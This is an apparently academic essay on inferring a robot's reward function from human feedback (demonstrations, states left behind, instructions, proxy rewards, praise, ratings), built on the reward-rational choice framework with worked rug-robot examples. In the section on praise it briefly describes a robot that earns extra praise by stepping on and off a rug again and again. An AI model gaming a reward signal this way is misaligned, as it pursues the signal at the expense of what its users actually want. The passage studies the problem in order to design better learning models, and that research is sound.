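The sum over pasts does not fit the definition of a reward-rational choice as it stands, because the options in the choice rule are trajectories and what the robot observes is a state. Jeon and colleagues make it fit by treating the state itself as the person's choice. The choice set is every state the person could have left behind. The grounding function maps a state to a uniform distribution over the pasts that end there, and the choice rule then gives

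$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(s_0)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{s} \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(s)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

For a pristine rug, the two possible pasts are worth −1 and −3, so the state is worth their average, −2, under both hypotheses. A marked rug has only one possible past, the short path, which is worth −3 under R1 and +1 under R2. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a pristine rug is 0.731 under R1 and 0.047 under R2.

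| Model | Pristine rug under R1 | Pristine rug under R2 | Belief in R1 if the rug is pristine | Belief in R1 if it is marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over pasts | 0.893 | 0.133 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Choice of state | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

A belief of 0.94 is too high if the owner in fact chose a path. Watching the owner take either detour would give a belief of 0.87. The rug shows only that the owner took one of the detours, so it cannot justify more confidence than seeing which one the owner took.

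The cause is that the choice version averages the rewards before taking the exponential. Call the weight of the pristine state $w$. The odds in favour of R1 are then

$$\frac{w + e^{1}}{w + e^{-3}}$$

which increase as $w$ gets smaller. In the sum over pasts, $w$ is $e^{-1} + e^{-3}$, or 0.42, and most of it comes from the ordinary detour. In the choice version it is $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. The lower weight makes a pristine rug look like a greater sacrifice, which only an owner who disliked walking on it would be likely to make.

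Part of the drop comes from dividing by the number of pasts, which would by itself raise the belief to 0.92. The rest comes from weighting the long detour as heavily as the ordinary one, although an owner would take it far less often. The effect grows when less likely pasts are included. Suppose the owner could also have wandered around the bare floor for 16 steps, for a reward of −11. Hardly anyone would do this, so the sum over pasts barely changes, but the average for a pristine rug falls to −5 and the choice version's belief in R1 rises to 0.98.

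The averaging can mislead the robot even when the owner never makes a mistake. Suppose each step on the rug carries an extra penalty of 1.2, so that the short path is worth −1.4. The owner takes the detour, worth −1, and leaves the rug pristine. With infinite $\beta$, the choice version requires the average value of the pasts that leave the rug pristine, which is −2, to be at least as high as the value of the short path. The robot concludes that the extra penalty is at least 1.5, which rules out the true value.

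Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their formula differs from the original. They write that the two would agree only if choice probabilities were proportional to reward rather than to its exponential. Even then, averaging would generally match the original only if every state had the same number of pasts.

The choice version has two advantages. It is unaffected by near-copies of paths that lead to the same state. Ten equivalent short paths across the rug would distort the sum over pasts just as they distort a demonstration, but the choice version would stay at 0.94. It can also be easier to compute. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot can calculate each state's average features once and reuse them for every candidate reward function. The sum over pasts needs a new calculation for each candidate, because the probability of each past depends on the reward. Neither advantage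 makes averaging a better description of an owner who picks a good path and leaves the rug in whatever state results.

### Traces that nobody chose

Whether a state counts as a choice depends on what the person was doing. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, a state someone must have chosen because they took the trouble to arrange the shoes. Household robotics has continued to use this kind of evidence. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) sets a robot the task of putting away new objects according to a user's preferences by observing how things are already arranged, without asking. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) describes arrangements by how well things fit the space, how easy frequently used items are to reach, which things belong together, and where people would expect to find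 them. A planner that used participants' preferences on these four criteria produced arrangements close to the participants' own.

Both formulas stop counting reward when the robot arrives, so they leave out any benefit the person expected after that. For example, a person might put the coffee within easy reach, next to the kettle, putting in effort now so that many later mornings are easier. A robot could correct for this by adding the future reward the person expected, as Marklund and Van Roy do for unfinished clips.

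Other traces are by-products. *What happened here?*, by Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, mentions a footprint in the mud and a dirty coffee mug on a desk. The person with the mug chose to drink coffee and perhaps chose not to wash up, but probably never compared a desk with a dirty mug to other possible desks. The sum over pasts handles this well because it finds the behaviour that best explains the mug. The choice version evaluates the mug by averaging over every way it could have become dirty, including making coffee and pouring it down the sink.

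Jeon and colleagues accept that people often "leak" information without meaning to communicate. Their definition covers these cases because someone who walks around a rug in an empty house is still making a choice. But people don't choose the by-products of their actions, so for these it is more accurate to treat the path as the person's choice and the state as an incomplete view of it. Shah and colleagues' formula does this by keeping the Boltzmann-rational person and adding a model of what the robot sees, which the definition lacks.

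Some traces don't reflect a preference even indirectly. A chewed pencil suggests that its owner was anxious, as Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger point out in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*. Under both formulas, tooth marks can only be a mistake or something the owner wanted, so a robot that found a drawer full of chewed pencils would infer that their owner likes them chewed. To avoid this, it would need a model of people that includes habits and moods as well as rewards.

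People also want things that human action did not produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of what people do, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants to keep it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but potentially an important one for more capable systems.

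## Instructions, proxy rewards, praise and ratings

Only convention connects an instruction, a written reward function, praise or a score out of ten to behaviour, and the grounding function has to supply that convention. A push, by contrast, moves a robot's arm regardless of how anyone interprets it.

### Instructions and their alternatives

Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction as a choice from all the sentences the person might have said about the task. They ground each sentence in the trajectories that comply with it, giving each of those trajectories equal probability.

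Suppose the owner in the rug example says "stay off the rug". This instruction is worth −2 under either hypothesis, so what the robot learns depends on what else the owner could have said. If the only alternative was "go to the goal", which all three paths satisfy, that alternative is worth −2.33 under R1 and −1 under R2. With $\beta = 1$, the owner says "stay off the rug" with probability 0.58 under R1 and 0.27 under R2, and the robot's belief in R1 rises from 0.5 to 0.68. If the owner could also have said "take the shortest way", which is worth −3 under R1 and +1 under R2, the probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.04. The belief then rises from 0.5 to 0.92, because an owner who didn't mind about the rug would most likely have asked for the shortest way.

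What else the owner could have said can reverse what a vague sentence implies. "Go to the goal" rules out none of the three paths. When the only alternative is "stay off the rug", hearing "go to the goal" lowers the belief in R1 to 0.36, because an owner who minded would probably have mentioned the rug. When "take the shortest way" is also available, hearing "go to the goal" raises the belief to 0.75, because an owner who didn't mind would probably have asked for the shortest way.

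Linguists call this pragmatic inference. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, most listeners conclude that she did not eat all of them, since she could have said "all". Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that hears "Do not go into the water". The robot could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so.

Giving every consistent trajectory the same probability is a crude convention. A conference reviewer of the paper by Jeon and colleagues pointed to instructions such as "prefer to avoid water", which require weighting trajectories instead of dividing them into allowed and forbidden. The framework permits other distributions, and the choice slightly changes the result even for a plain order. If the owner expects that a robot told to stay off the rug will take the ordinary detour nine times out of ten, "stay off the rug" is worth −1.2 instead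 of −2. With the other two sentences unchanged, the belief in R1 is 0.88 instead of 0.92.

### Informative speakers and useful speakers

Jeon and colleagues state that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic inference. That model has three parts. A literal listener, $L_0$, takes words at their dictionary meaning and discards every state of the world that the sentence rules out. A speaker, who knows the true state $w$, chooses a sentence $u$ with probability

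$$P_S(u \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, U(u, w)\right), \qquad U(u, w) = \log P_{L_0}(w \mid u)$$

A pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice. This has the same structure as reward-rational choice, but a different utility $U$. The standard speaker tries to be informative, by making the literal listener as confident as possible of the truth, while Jeon and colleagues' speaker tries to get behaviour with a high reward.

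In the rug example, this changes the robot's conclusions. Suppose the owner first picks a path by the choice rule and then chooses a sentence to tell the robot which path it is. If the owner picked either detour, "stay off the rug" leaves the literal listener with two candidates and "go to the goal" leaves it with three, so at $\beta = 1$ the owner uses the first sentence 60% of the time. An informative speaker never says "take the shortest way" in this case because it would be false.

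| Sentences available | What the owner says | Belief in R1, reward-maximising speaker | Belief in R1, informative speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay off the rug", "go to the goal" | "Stay off the rug" | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| "Stay off the rug", "go to the goal" | "Go to the goal" | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| The same and "take the shortest way" | "Stay off the rug" | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| The same and "take the shortest way" | "Go to the goal" | 0.75 | 0.59 |

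The meaning of "go to the goal" reverses for both speakers, so both support pragmatic inference, but the numbers differ. For the informative speaker, adding "take the shortest way" does not change the meaning of "stay off the rug" at all.

The equivalence does hold if the rational speech acts model is allowed to use any utility. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), for instance, describes models of polite speech that combine informativeness with a social utility. If the utility is expected reward, the speaker is the one Jeon and colleagues describe.

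The usual laboratory task, a reference game, hides the difference. A speaker has to get a listener to pick one object, and all the others are worthless. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated an informative speaker, a speaker who wants one particular action and a speaker who maximises the listener's expected reward. All three behaved identically in a reference game. The researchers then gave every object a value based on its colour and shape, and let the speaker announce the value of one feature. The informative speaker always told the truth. The reward-maximising speaker did so only 36% of the time, because exaggerating a feature's value made the listener more likely to pick the best object available. Its listeners earned 1.28 on average, compared with 0.54 for listeners of the informative speaker, but did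 slightly worse when they applied what they had heard to other sets of objects.

### What people choose to say

The same group then tested the reward-maximising speaker model on people. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compared instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which give the value of a feature. Participants played a guide advising tourists who were picking mushrooms, and could give either an instruction ("pick the spotted red one") or a description ("blue mushrooms are worth −2"). A description doesn't specify a set of compliant trajectories, so grounding it requires a model of how the listener updates its beliefs about the reward and then acts on them.

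Which is better depends on how long the listener will act alone. If the listener will make $H$ choices, the first in a situation the speaker can see and the rest in unknown ones, the speaker's utility is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

where the two terms are the expected reward of a choice in the visible situation and in a random future one. An instruction works best for a single choice but is useless if the named mushroom isn't there next time. In simulations, speakers switched from instructions to descriptions as $H$ grew, and with a long enough horizon they described a feature that no mushroom in view possessed.

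People made the same switch, mostly giving instructions to tourists who would visit only the patch in view and descriptions to those with one or three more patches ahead. The 99 participants left after attention checks each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. All but three used both instructions and descriptions.

A robot can use this pattern to judge how far to generalise, since an instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking only of the present case. Sumers and colleagues measured how well a listener would do in future situations after a single message. A literal listener earned 0.79 on average, listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the assumption, and a listener that inferred both the horizon and the reward earned 0.94.

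Unlike reward-maximising speakers, the participants regularly chose a true description when an exaggerated one would have earned the tourist more. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) found in two later experiments that people pursue both accurate beliefs and good actions, and give up some of each when the two conflict. This is direct evidence against models in which speakers care only about reward or only about informing. It also helps a robot, which can learn more from a description if it can assume that the description is probably true.

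The mushroom guides chose their messages from menus, so the researchers knew the choice set exactly. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied messages that people wrote in their own words. They paired online workers and gave one worker in each pair a hidden set of preferences about flights. Over several rounds, that worker told the other which of three flights to book. This produced 2,568 messages, ranging from "jetblue one" to long descriptions of preferences. Nobody can list everything a worker might have typed, so Lin and colleagues' model used short messages from the training data as a stand-in for the choice set.

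Their results show a limit of grounding sentences in trajectories. Suppose that "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" pick out the same flight. Under the choice rule, the two phrases have the same reward, and therefore the same probability, whatever the traveller wants, so a robot that uses the rule must draw the same conclusion from either. But saying "the JetBlue flight" suggests that the traveller cares about the airline.

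Lin and colleagues' speaker therefore chooses words partly to get the right flight and partly to describe the reward. They tested how often each model's inferred preferences picked the best of three flights in new situations, where guessing would be right a third of the time:

| What the model learns from | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the message refers to | 52.8% |
| Only the message as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
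| Both | 59.1% |

For comparison, knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the rest would give 60.2%. The test used the 91 games in which the players communicated best, so the figures may be higher than for typical conversation. The flight became more useful as messages accumulated, because travellers kept mentioning the same few strong preferences, while each new flight gave some information about all eight.

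The framework can recover part of what it loses here by grounding a sentence in the listener's behaviour over many future choices, as Sumers and colleagues do. A listener who hears "the JetBlue flight" may book JetBlue again next month, while one who hears "the expensive flight" may not, so the two phrases have different rewards.

### Reward functions as evidence

Even a reward function written in code can be ambiguous, because people write it with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target over dirt and grass. She writes a reward function that favours dirt and tests it on maps with both. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot drives into lava when it encounters some.

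Their proposal is to treat the written reward, or proxy, as evidence about the true one, to be interpreted in light of the environment where Alice tested it. They assume she is likely to write a proxy $\tilde{r}$ if it makes the robot behave well in the training environment $\tilde{M}$, as judged by the true reward $r$:

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{r}, \tilde{M})}\left[r(\xi)\right]\right)$$

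Here $\pi$ is the behaviour that results from giving the robot the proxy. Alice's choice of proxy fits the reward-rational choice model without modification. The options are the reward functions she could have written, and the grounding function maps each to the robot's behaviour in training.

Suppose the rug robot's designer can write a proxy reward with or without a penalty of 2 for each step on the rug, and leaves the penalty out. If the designer tested the robot in a room with a bare floor, both proxies produced the same behaviour there, so the omission gives no evidence about the true reward and the belief in R1 stays at 0.5. If the test room was the one with the rug, the proxy without the penalty sent the robot across it. A designer who minded would have had reason to include the penalty, so the belief in R1 falls to 0.12. Similarly, a penalty of 50 would be no stronger evidence than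 a penalty of 2, because both send the robot around the rug.

A robot that infers the right uncertainty may still cross the rug, because at a belief of 0.5 the short path is worth −1 on average, the same as the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that maximises average reward ignores how uncertain it is, so they have it plan for the worst case among the rewards it considers plausible. The short path could be worth −3 and the detour is certainly worth −1, so the robot takes the detour.

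They tested the combination in a grid world they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions:

- The robot could recognise each type of terrain, including lava, but the proxy had no meaningful value for lava.
- Two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other.
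- The robot saw only 50 raw numbers for each square, and the proxy was a formula fitted to samples of dirt, grass and target.
- The robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy depended on the classification.

Robots that treated the proxy reward as the true reward drove into lava. Those that used inverse reward design avoided it reliably in the first two versions and did nearly as well with raw numbers. The version with the classifier was much harder for every method, because the classifier could label a square of lava as the target.

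Nobody outside the research team designed a reward in this experiment. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the first two versions and wrote them themselves in the others, so the results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. Cautious planning also accounts for part of the success. The training maps contained no evidence about lava, and the robot avoided it because it was unfamiliar, not because it was bad. The drawback, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot would have avoided a pot of gold too. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer.

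The method requires more information than the proxy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the robot also knows which other proxies the designer could have chosen and how each would have made it behave. The robot must know the training environment too. If it wrongly believes that the designer tested it in the room with the rug, it will lower its belief in R1 to 0.12 and walk across the rug.

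The calculation is also computationally demanding, because the denominator covers every proxy the designer could have written, and evaluating each one means solving a planning problem. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations replaces the proxy with the behaviour it produces in training. The robot then learns as if it had seen $\beta$ demonstrations of that behaviour, with a higher $\beta$ representing more trust in the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the same model to make the designer's work easier. The designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them, and the robot combines them by assuming that the proxies are independent given the true reward.

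Inverse reward design is closely related to pragmatic inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the reward designer to a speaker who chooses words for a literal listener. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) makes the reverse comparison and treats speaking as a way of designing rewards for someone else.

### Praise and the behaviour people expected

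Training a robot to maximize praise, with each "good robot" from a person counted as a reward of +1, can lead to behavior the person didn't want. A robot that earns praise whenever it steps off the rug can keep stepping back on and off to earn more.

Jeon and colleagues instead make praise and punishment a choice between two options. Praise maps to the trajectory the robot took, $\xi_R$, and punishment maps to the trajectory the person expected, $\xi_{\text{expected}}$. The probability of praise is then

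$$P(+1 \mid r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \, r(\xi_R)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \, r(\xi_R)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \, r(\xi_{\text{expected}})\right)}$$

This makes praise a comparison in which the robot sees only one of the two options. If the rug robot takes the detour and its owner praises it, the meaning depends entirely on the other:

| Path the owner expected | Probability of praise under R1 | Probability of praise under R2 | Belief in R1 after praise |
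|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Detour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long detour | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

An owner who expected the long detour is pleased with the shorter route whether or not they mind about the rug. A robot that doesn't know what its owner expected, and gives each path a probability of one third, ends up with a belief of 0.60.

The evidence that expectations matter comes from an experiment on training a virtual dog. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, for severe punishment, and 50, for high praise. The researchers had scripted the dog. In its first two runs it was "bad" and walked straight through the green, "alright" and took a needlessly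 long way around, or "good" and took the best route. In the third run every dog did the "alright" behaviour. The trainers' responses to the first step of that run were:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that the rest punished. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01). This rules out any model in which praise depends only on the step.

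But the results don't fit Jeon and colleagues' formula neatly either, if people expect the dog to do what it did before. A dog that repeats its "alright" behaviour has done what its trainer expected, so the formula predicts that praise and punishment are equally likely. Instead, those trainers gave the lowest average response. The formula also predicts that they would be kinder than the trainers of the "good" dog, which had got worse, but their average was lower, though not significantly.

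MacGlashan and colleagues' own model has the same difficulty. They propose that feedback follows the advantage function,

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

which measures how much better an action is than the robot's usual behaviour $\pi$. This too is zero when the robot does what it always does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), a follow-up, describes the comparison differently, as being between the robot's recent behaviour and the behaviour the trainer wants. That explains why trainers punished the unimproved "alright" dog, but not why they praised the formerly "bad" one for a step that was still short of the best. Trainers may have expected each dog to do somewhat better than last time. Whatever the right answer is, the robot has to guess the person's standard, and the standard moves as the robot learns.

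The advantage function captures a useful habit of trainers, who tend to praise a good action less once the learner does it reliably. A robot that treats feedback as an absolute score can misread the fading praise as a sign that the action has become worse. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case in which this mistake made a robot unlearn what it had been taught.

### Why ratings do not fit

One of the reviewers of the paper by Jeon and colleagues asked whether there was any feedback that the framework could not handle. Numeric ratings are a good candidate. When Metz and colleagues wrote six kinds of feedback in the terms of the framework, they made the choice set for a rating the range of possible scores for a trajectory $\xi$, and mapped every score to the trajectory itself:

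$$\psi(\xi, \text{score}) = \xi$$

All the options then have the same reward, so the choice rule gives them the same probability. On a scale from 1 to 10, the person gives each score with probability 0.1, however good or bad the trajectory was. Under Bayes' rule, no number of ratings will change the robot's beliefs. The constraint version is also uninformative, because it only requires $r(\xi)$ to be at least as large as itself.

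Metz and colleagues list a different constraint, that the trajectory's reward equals its score. This doesn't follow from the choice rule, and when training on ratings they use regression instead of the rule, adjusting a neural network to minimise the squared difference between the score and the total reward the network predicts. Regression treats scores as evenly spaced, so that going from 2 to 3 means as much as going from 8 to 9. That was nearly true of their data, since they had simulated the ratings by dividing the range of total rewards into ten equal parts, but people's ratings are unlikely to be so evenly spaced.

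Treating a score as a probability does not make the framework fit ratings either. Suppose a score of 7 out of 10 means a 70% chance that the robot repeats the behaviour and a 30% chance that it does something else. The options now have different rewards, but the average reward rises or falls steadily with the score, so the best choice is always at one end of the scale and a careful person would never give a 7. A modeller could invent a more elaborate grounding that makes middling scores worthwhile, but it would have little to do with what people do when they rate something. A person who gives a 7 is reporting a judgement and need not be choosing between behaviours.

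Baur and colleagues model the judgement directly, using a standard statistical method called ordered logit. The person perceives the trajectory's reward with some random error, and a series of cutpoints $\psi_1 < \psi_2 < \dots$ (unrelated to the grounding function) divides the range of perceived rewards into scores. The probability of score $k$ is

$$P(k \mid \xi, r) = F\left(\psi_k - r(\xi)\right) - F\left(\psi_{k-1} - r(\xi)\right)$$

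where $F$ is the S-shaped logistic curve, $\psi_0$ is minus infinity and the last cutpoint is plus infinity. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so the model uses only the order of the scores.

With two scores there is a single cutpoint between them, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{good} \mid \xi, r) = \frac{\exp\left(r(\xi)\right)}{\exp\left(r(\xi)\right) + \exp(\psi_1)}$$

This is the formula for praise at $\beta = 1$, with the cutpoint replacing the reward of the expected path. A thumbs-up therefore fits the framework if the person's standard corresponds to some trajectory. With three or more scores, a middle score is most likely when the reward is neither high nor low. A choice between the robot's path and one expected path cannot produce that pattern.

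Ordered logit has the same problem as praise, because the robot cannot observe the cutpoints. Suppose the rug robot takes the short path and its owner can rate the path bad, acceptable or good. A lenient owner with cutpoints at −2 and 0 says "acceptable" with probability 0.22 under both hypotheses, so the robot learns nothing from that rating. A strict owner with cutpoints at 0 and 2 says it with probability 0.04 under R1 and 0.46 under R2, so the robot's belief in R1 falls to 0.08.

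## Several kinds of feedback at once, and the choice of kind as evidence

Reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS admired the unification in Jeon and colleagues' paper, but several doubted its usefulness. One wrote that the best formalisms, like the periodic table, reveal something new through a good arrangement, and that this one revealed no new method. Another found no empirical evaluation and asked what anyone could now do or think that they could not before. A third objected that the framework ignored the effort of giving feedback. Flying a helicopter, for instance, is much harder to demonstrate than to judge.

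Jeon and colleagues argue that a robot with one model for all kinds of feedback can combine them, work out which kind to ask for next, and draw conclusions from the kind a person chose to give.

### Combining the evidence

A robot might see a demonstration during training, a correction once it is at work, and later a press of the off switch. If each is a reward-rational choice, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities:

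$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\left(\beta_i \, r(\psi_i(c_i))\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp\left(\beta_i \, r(\psi_i(c))\right)}$$

Each piece of feedback has its own choice set, grounding function and rationality coefficient. Suppose the owner in the rug example demonstrates the detour, and on another day stops the robot one step along the short path. With $\beta = 1$ for both, the demonstration favours R1 by 6.7 to 1 and the stop favours it by 7.4 to 1, so together they favour it by about 50 to 1. The demonstration alone would raise the belief in R1 to 0.87 and the stop alone would raise it to 0.88, while the two together raise it to 0.98.

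Multiplying is correct only if the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is fixed. An owner who misjudges where the rug ends may make the same error in both the demonstration and the press, and multiplying would then count one mistake as two pieces of evidence. Jeon and colleagues consider this independence assumption natural when an engineer decides which kind of feedback the person gives at each stage.

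The coefficients act as weights on the kinds of feedback. If the robot assumes $\beta = 0.5$ for presses, the same press favours R1 by only 2.7 to 1. Mehta and Losey also train one reward model on several kinds of feedback, but they set the balance by hand, choosing how many training comparisons to draw from each kind. Using the coefficients is less arbitrary, provided their values are known.

Any set of models that give the probability of a person's feedback under each reward function could be multiplied in the same way, whether or not they use the choice rule. The framework adds a way to write such a model for kinds of feedback that lacked one, such as "off".

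Jeon and colleagues gave an example in which a robot arm has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 candidate reward functions and used the constraint version of the model. A written reward that worked in two training environments ruled out many candidates, but some of the remaining ones brought the arm too close to the person or the table in two new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate gave the right behaviour in all four environments. The researchers chose the feedback themselves, knowing the true reward, so the example shows how different kinds of feedback can be combined but not how much feedback a real user would need to give.

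### Choosing what to ask for

A robot that can predict the answers to a question can also estimate how much it would learn from asking. Jeon and colleagues propose that it request the kind of feedback with the highest expected information gain:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(c_i \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c_i \mid r') \, b(r')}\right]$$

Here $b$ is the robot's current belief. The average is over reward functions drawn from $b$ and the answers a person with each one would give. The fraction compares the probability of an answer under one reward function with its probability under the belief as a whole. If an answer is equally likely under every reward function, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the robot learns nothing from the answer.

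With logarithms to base 2, the gain is in bits, and one bit would settle the question between R1 and R2. For a robot that starts with even odds and assumes $\beta = 1$, the possible requests compare as follows:

| Request | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Compare the short path and the detour | 0.47 |
| Compare the short path and the long detour | 0.26 |
| Compare the detour and the long detour | 0 |
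| Demonstrate the way | 0.47 |

A well-chosen comparison gives as much information here as a demonstration, while one picked at random would give 0.24 bits on average. If there were more unknowns, such as whether the owner wants the robot to reach the goal at all, a demonstration could resolve several at once.

Jeon and colleagues say that using information gain to choose questions is not new. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses it to choose comparisons after an initial set of demonstrations, and explains its advantage over an older criterion called volume removal, which favours questions that would rule out many candidate reward functions. Volume removal can lead a robot to ask about two options that the person finds equally good, so the answer is nearly random. Information gain gives such questions less weight because it accounts for how confidently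 the person can answer.

Jeon and colleagues nevertheless used volume removal in their experiment on active selection, and treated every answer as a hard constraint. They built eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 squares, in which the reward depended on the colour of each square. The robot could ask for feedback in four of them. They used the other four to measure its regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on a reward function the robot still considered possible. The robot made ten requests in each run. One version could ask only for demonstrations, another only for comparisons, and a third for either. The results are averages over 50 true reward functions.

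The robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, but they soon stopped helping. Comparisons narrowed the candidates more slowly but eventually further. The robot that could ask for both had lower regret than the one with only demonstrations, and reached low regret in fewer requests than the one with only comparisons.

The rug example shows why comparisons catch up. Let $k$ again be the extra penalty for a step on the rug, and suppose its true value is 1.5 and the owner makes no mistakes. When the owner demonstrates the detour, the robot learns that $k$ is at least 1, and further demonstrations in the same room add nothing. But the owner can also compare the short path with the long detour, neither of which they would ever demonstrate. They prefer the short path, so the robot learns that $k$ is at most 2. If someone later blocks the demonstrated detour, the robot will know to cross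 the rug instead of taking the long detour.

The result supports the practice of other researchers, who had already fixed the order by hand, with demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. But the simulated people in the test never made mistakes. The selection rule also judged a demonstration by its average result and a comparison by its worst result, which biased the third robot towards demonstrations. The runs with a single kind of feedback show the same pattern without this bias.

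### The cost of an answer

In the rug example, information gain does not favor either the best comparison or a demonstration, but the owner would clearly prefer the comparison, because pointing at one of two pictures takes less effort than walking across the room. In the author response that NeurIPS published, Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robot could weigh information against the burden on the user, or work within a budget. The paper covers this in one sentence and describes it as straightforward.

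The subtraction is simple, but someone has to decide how many minutes of a person's time a bit of information is worth. Bits also differ in value. Learning whether $k$ is 2 or 3 gives the robot information, but in the room with the rug it would take the detour either way. A robot designed to save its owner time would ask only questions whose answers might change what it does.

Later work has filled in parts of this. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) models the time or mental effort that each format of feedback takes and the probability that the person will respond in that format. It assumes that any feedback the person gives is immediate and accurate, so it drops the reward-rational model of human error. The best kind of feedback to request also depends on how reliably the person gives each kind, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*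 (2023) points out that this reliability can change during a session as the person tires.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people attend to only some aspects of a task when they teach it. Their robot works out which aspects the earlier teaching left unclear, aims its comparisons at those, and explains to the person what each question is about. In simulation, this targeting beat a standard active learning method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with real users, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. The information-gain formula does not include the effect of the explanations, because it takes the person's reliability as given, and an explanation can improve that reliability.

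### Why this kind and not another

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the kind of feedback is fixed in advance. When a person can choose between kinds, that choice is also evidence. For example, an owner who switches the robot off when they could have pushed it onto a better path has passed up every path a push could have reached. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds the meta-choice, and it is their best answer to the demand for a new method. The NeurIPS meta-review, which summarized the reviewers' discussion, singled it out as a sufficiently novel and useful insight.

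They model it in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback and then an option within it. The value of a kind is the reward the person can expect from using it, with their own mistakes included:

$$V_i(r) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i) \, r(\psi_i(c)), \qquad P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_0 V_i(r)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_0 V_j(r)\right)}$$

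The coefficient $\beta_0$ sets how reliably the person picks the better kind. The probability of the feedback $c^*$ is then

$$P(c^* \mid r) = \sum_i P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i) \, P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r)$$

The sum has more than one term only for an option that belongs to several kinds of feedback, such as doing nothing. Because $V_i$ accounts for the person's mistakes, the model predicts that people will avoid kinds of feedback they are clumsy at giving, such as pushing a heavy robot arm.

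Suppose the rug robot is about to set out on the short path. Its owner can press the off switch, which is worth 0, or push the robot onto any of the three paths. For an owner who minds about the rug, the switch has an expected value of −0.14 and a push −1.43. For an owner who doesn't mind, the values are 0.73 and 0.70, because this owner will mostly let the robot carry on. With $\beta_0 = 1$, the first owner picks the switch 78% of the time and the second 51%. The robot's belief in R1 then depends on how deliberate it thinks the choice of kind was:

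| What the owner does | Choice of kind ignored | $\beta_0 = 1$ | $\beta_0 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the switch | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Pushes the robot onto the detour | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

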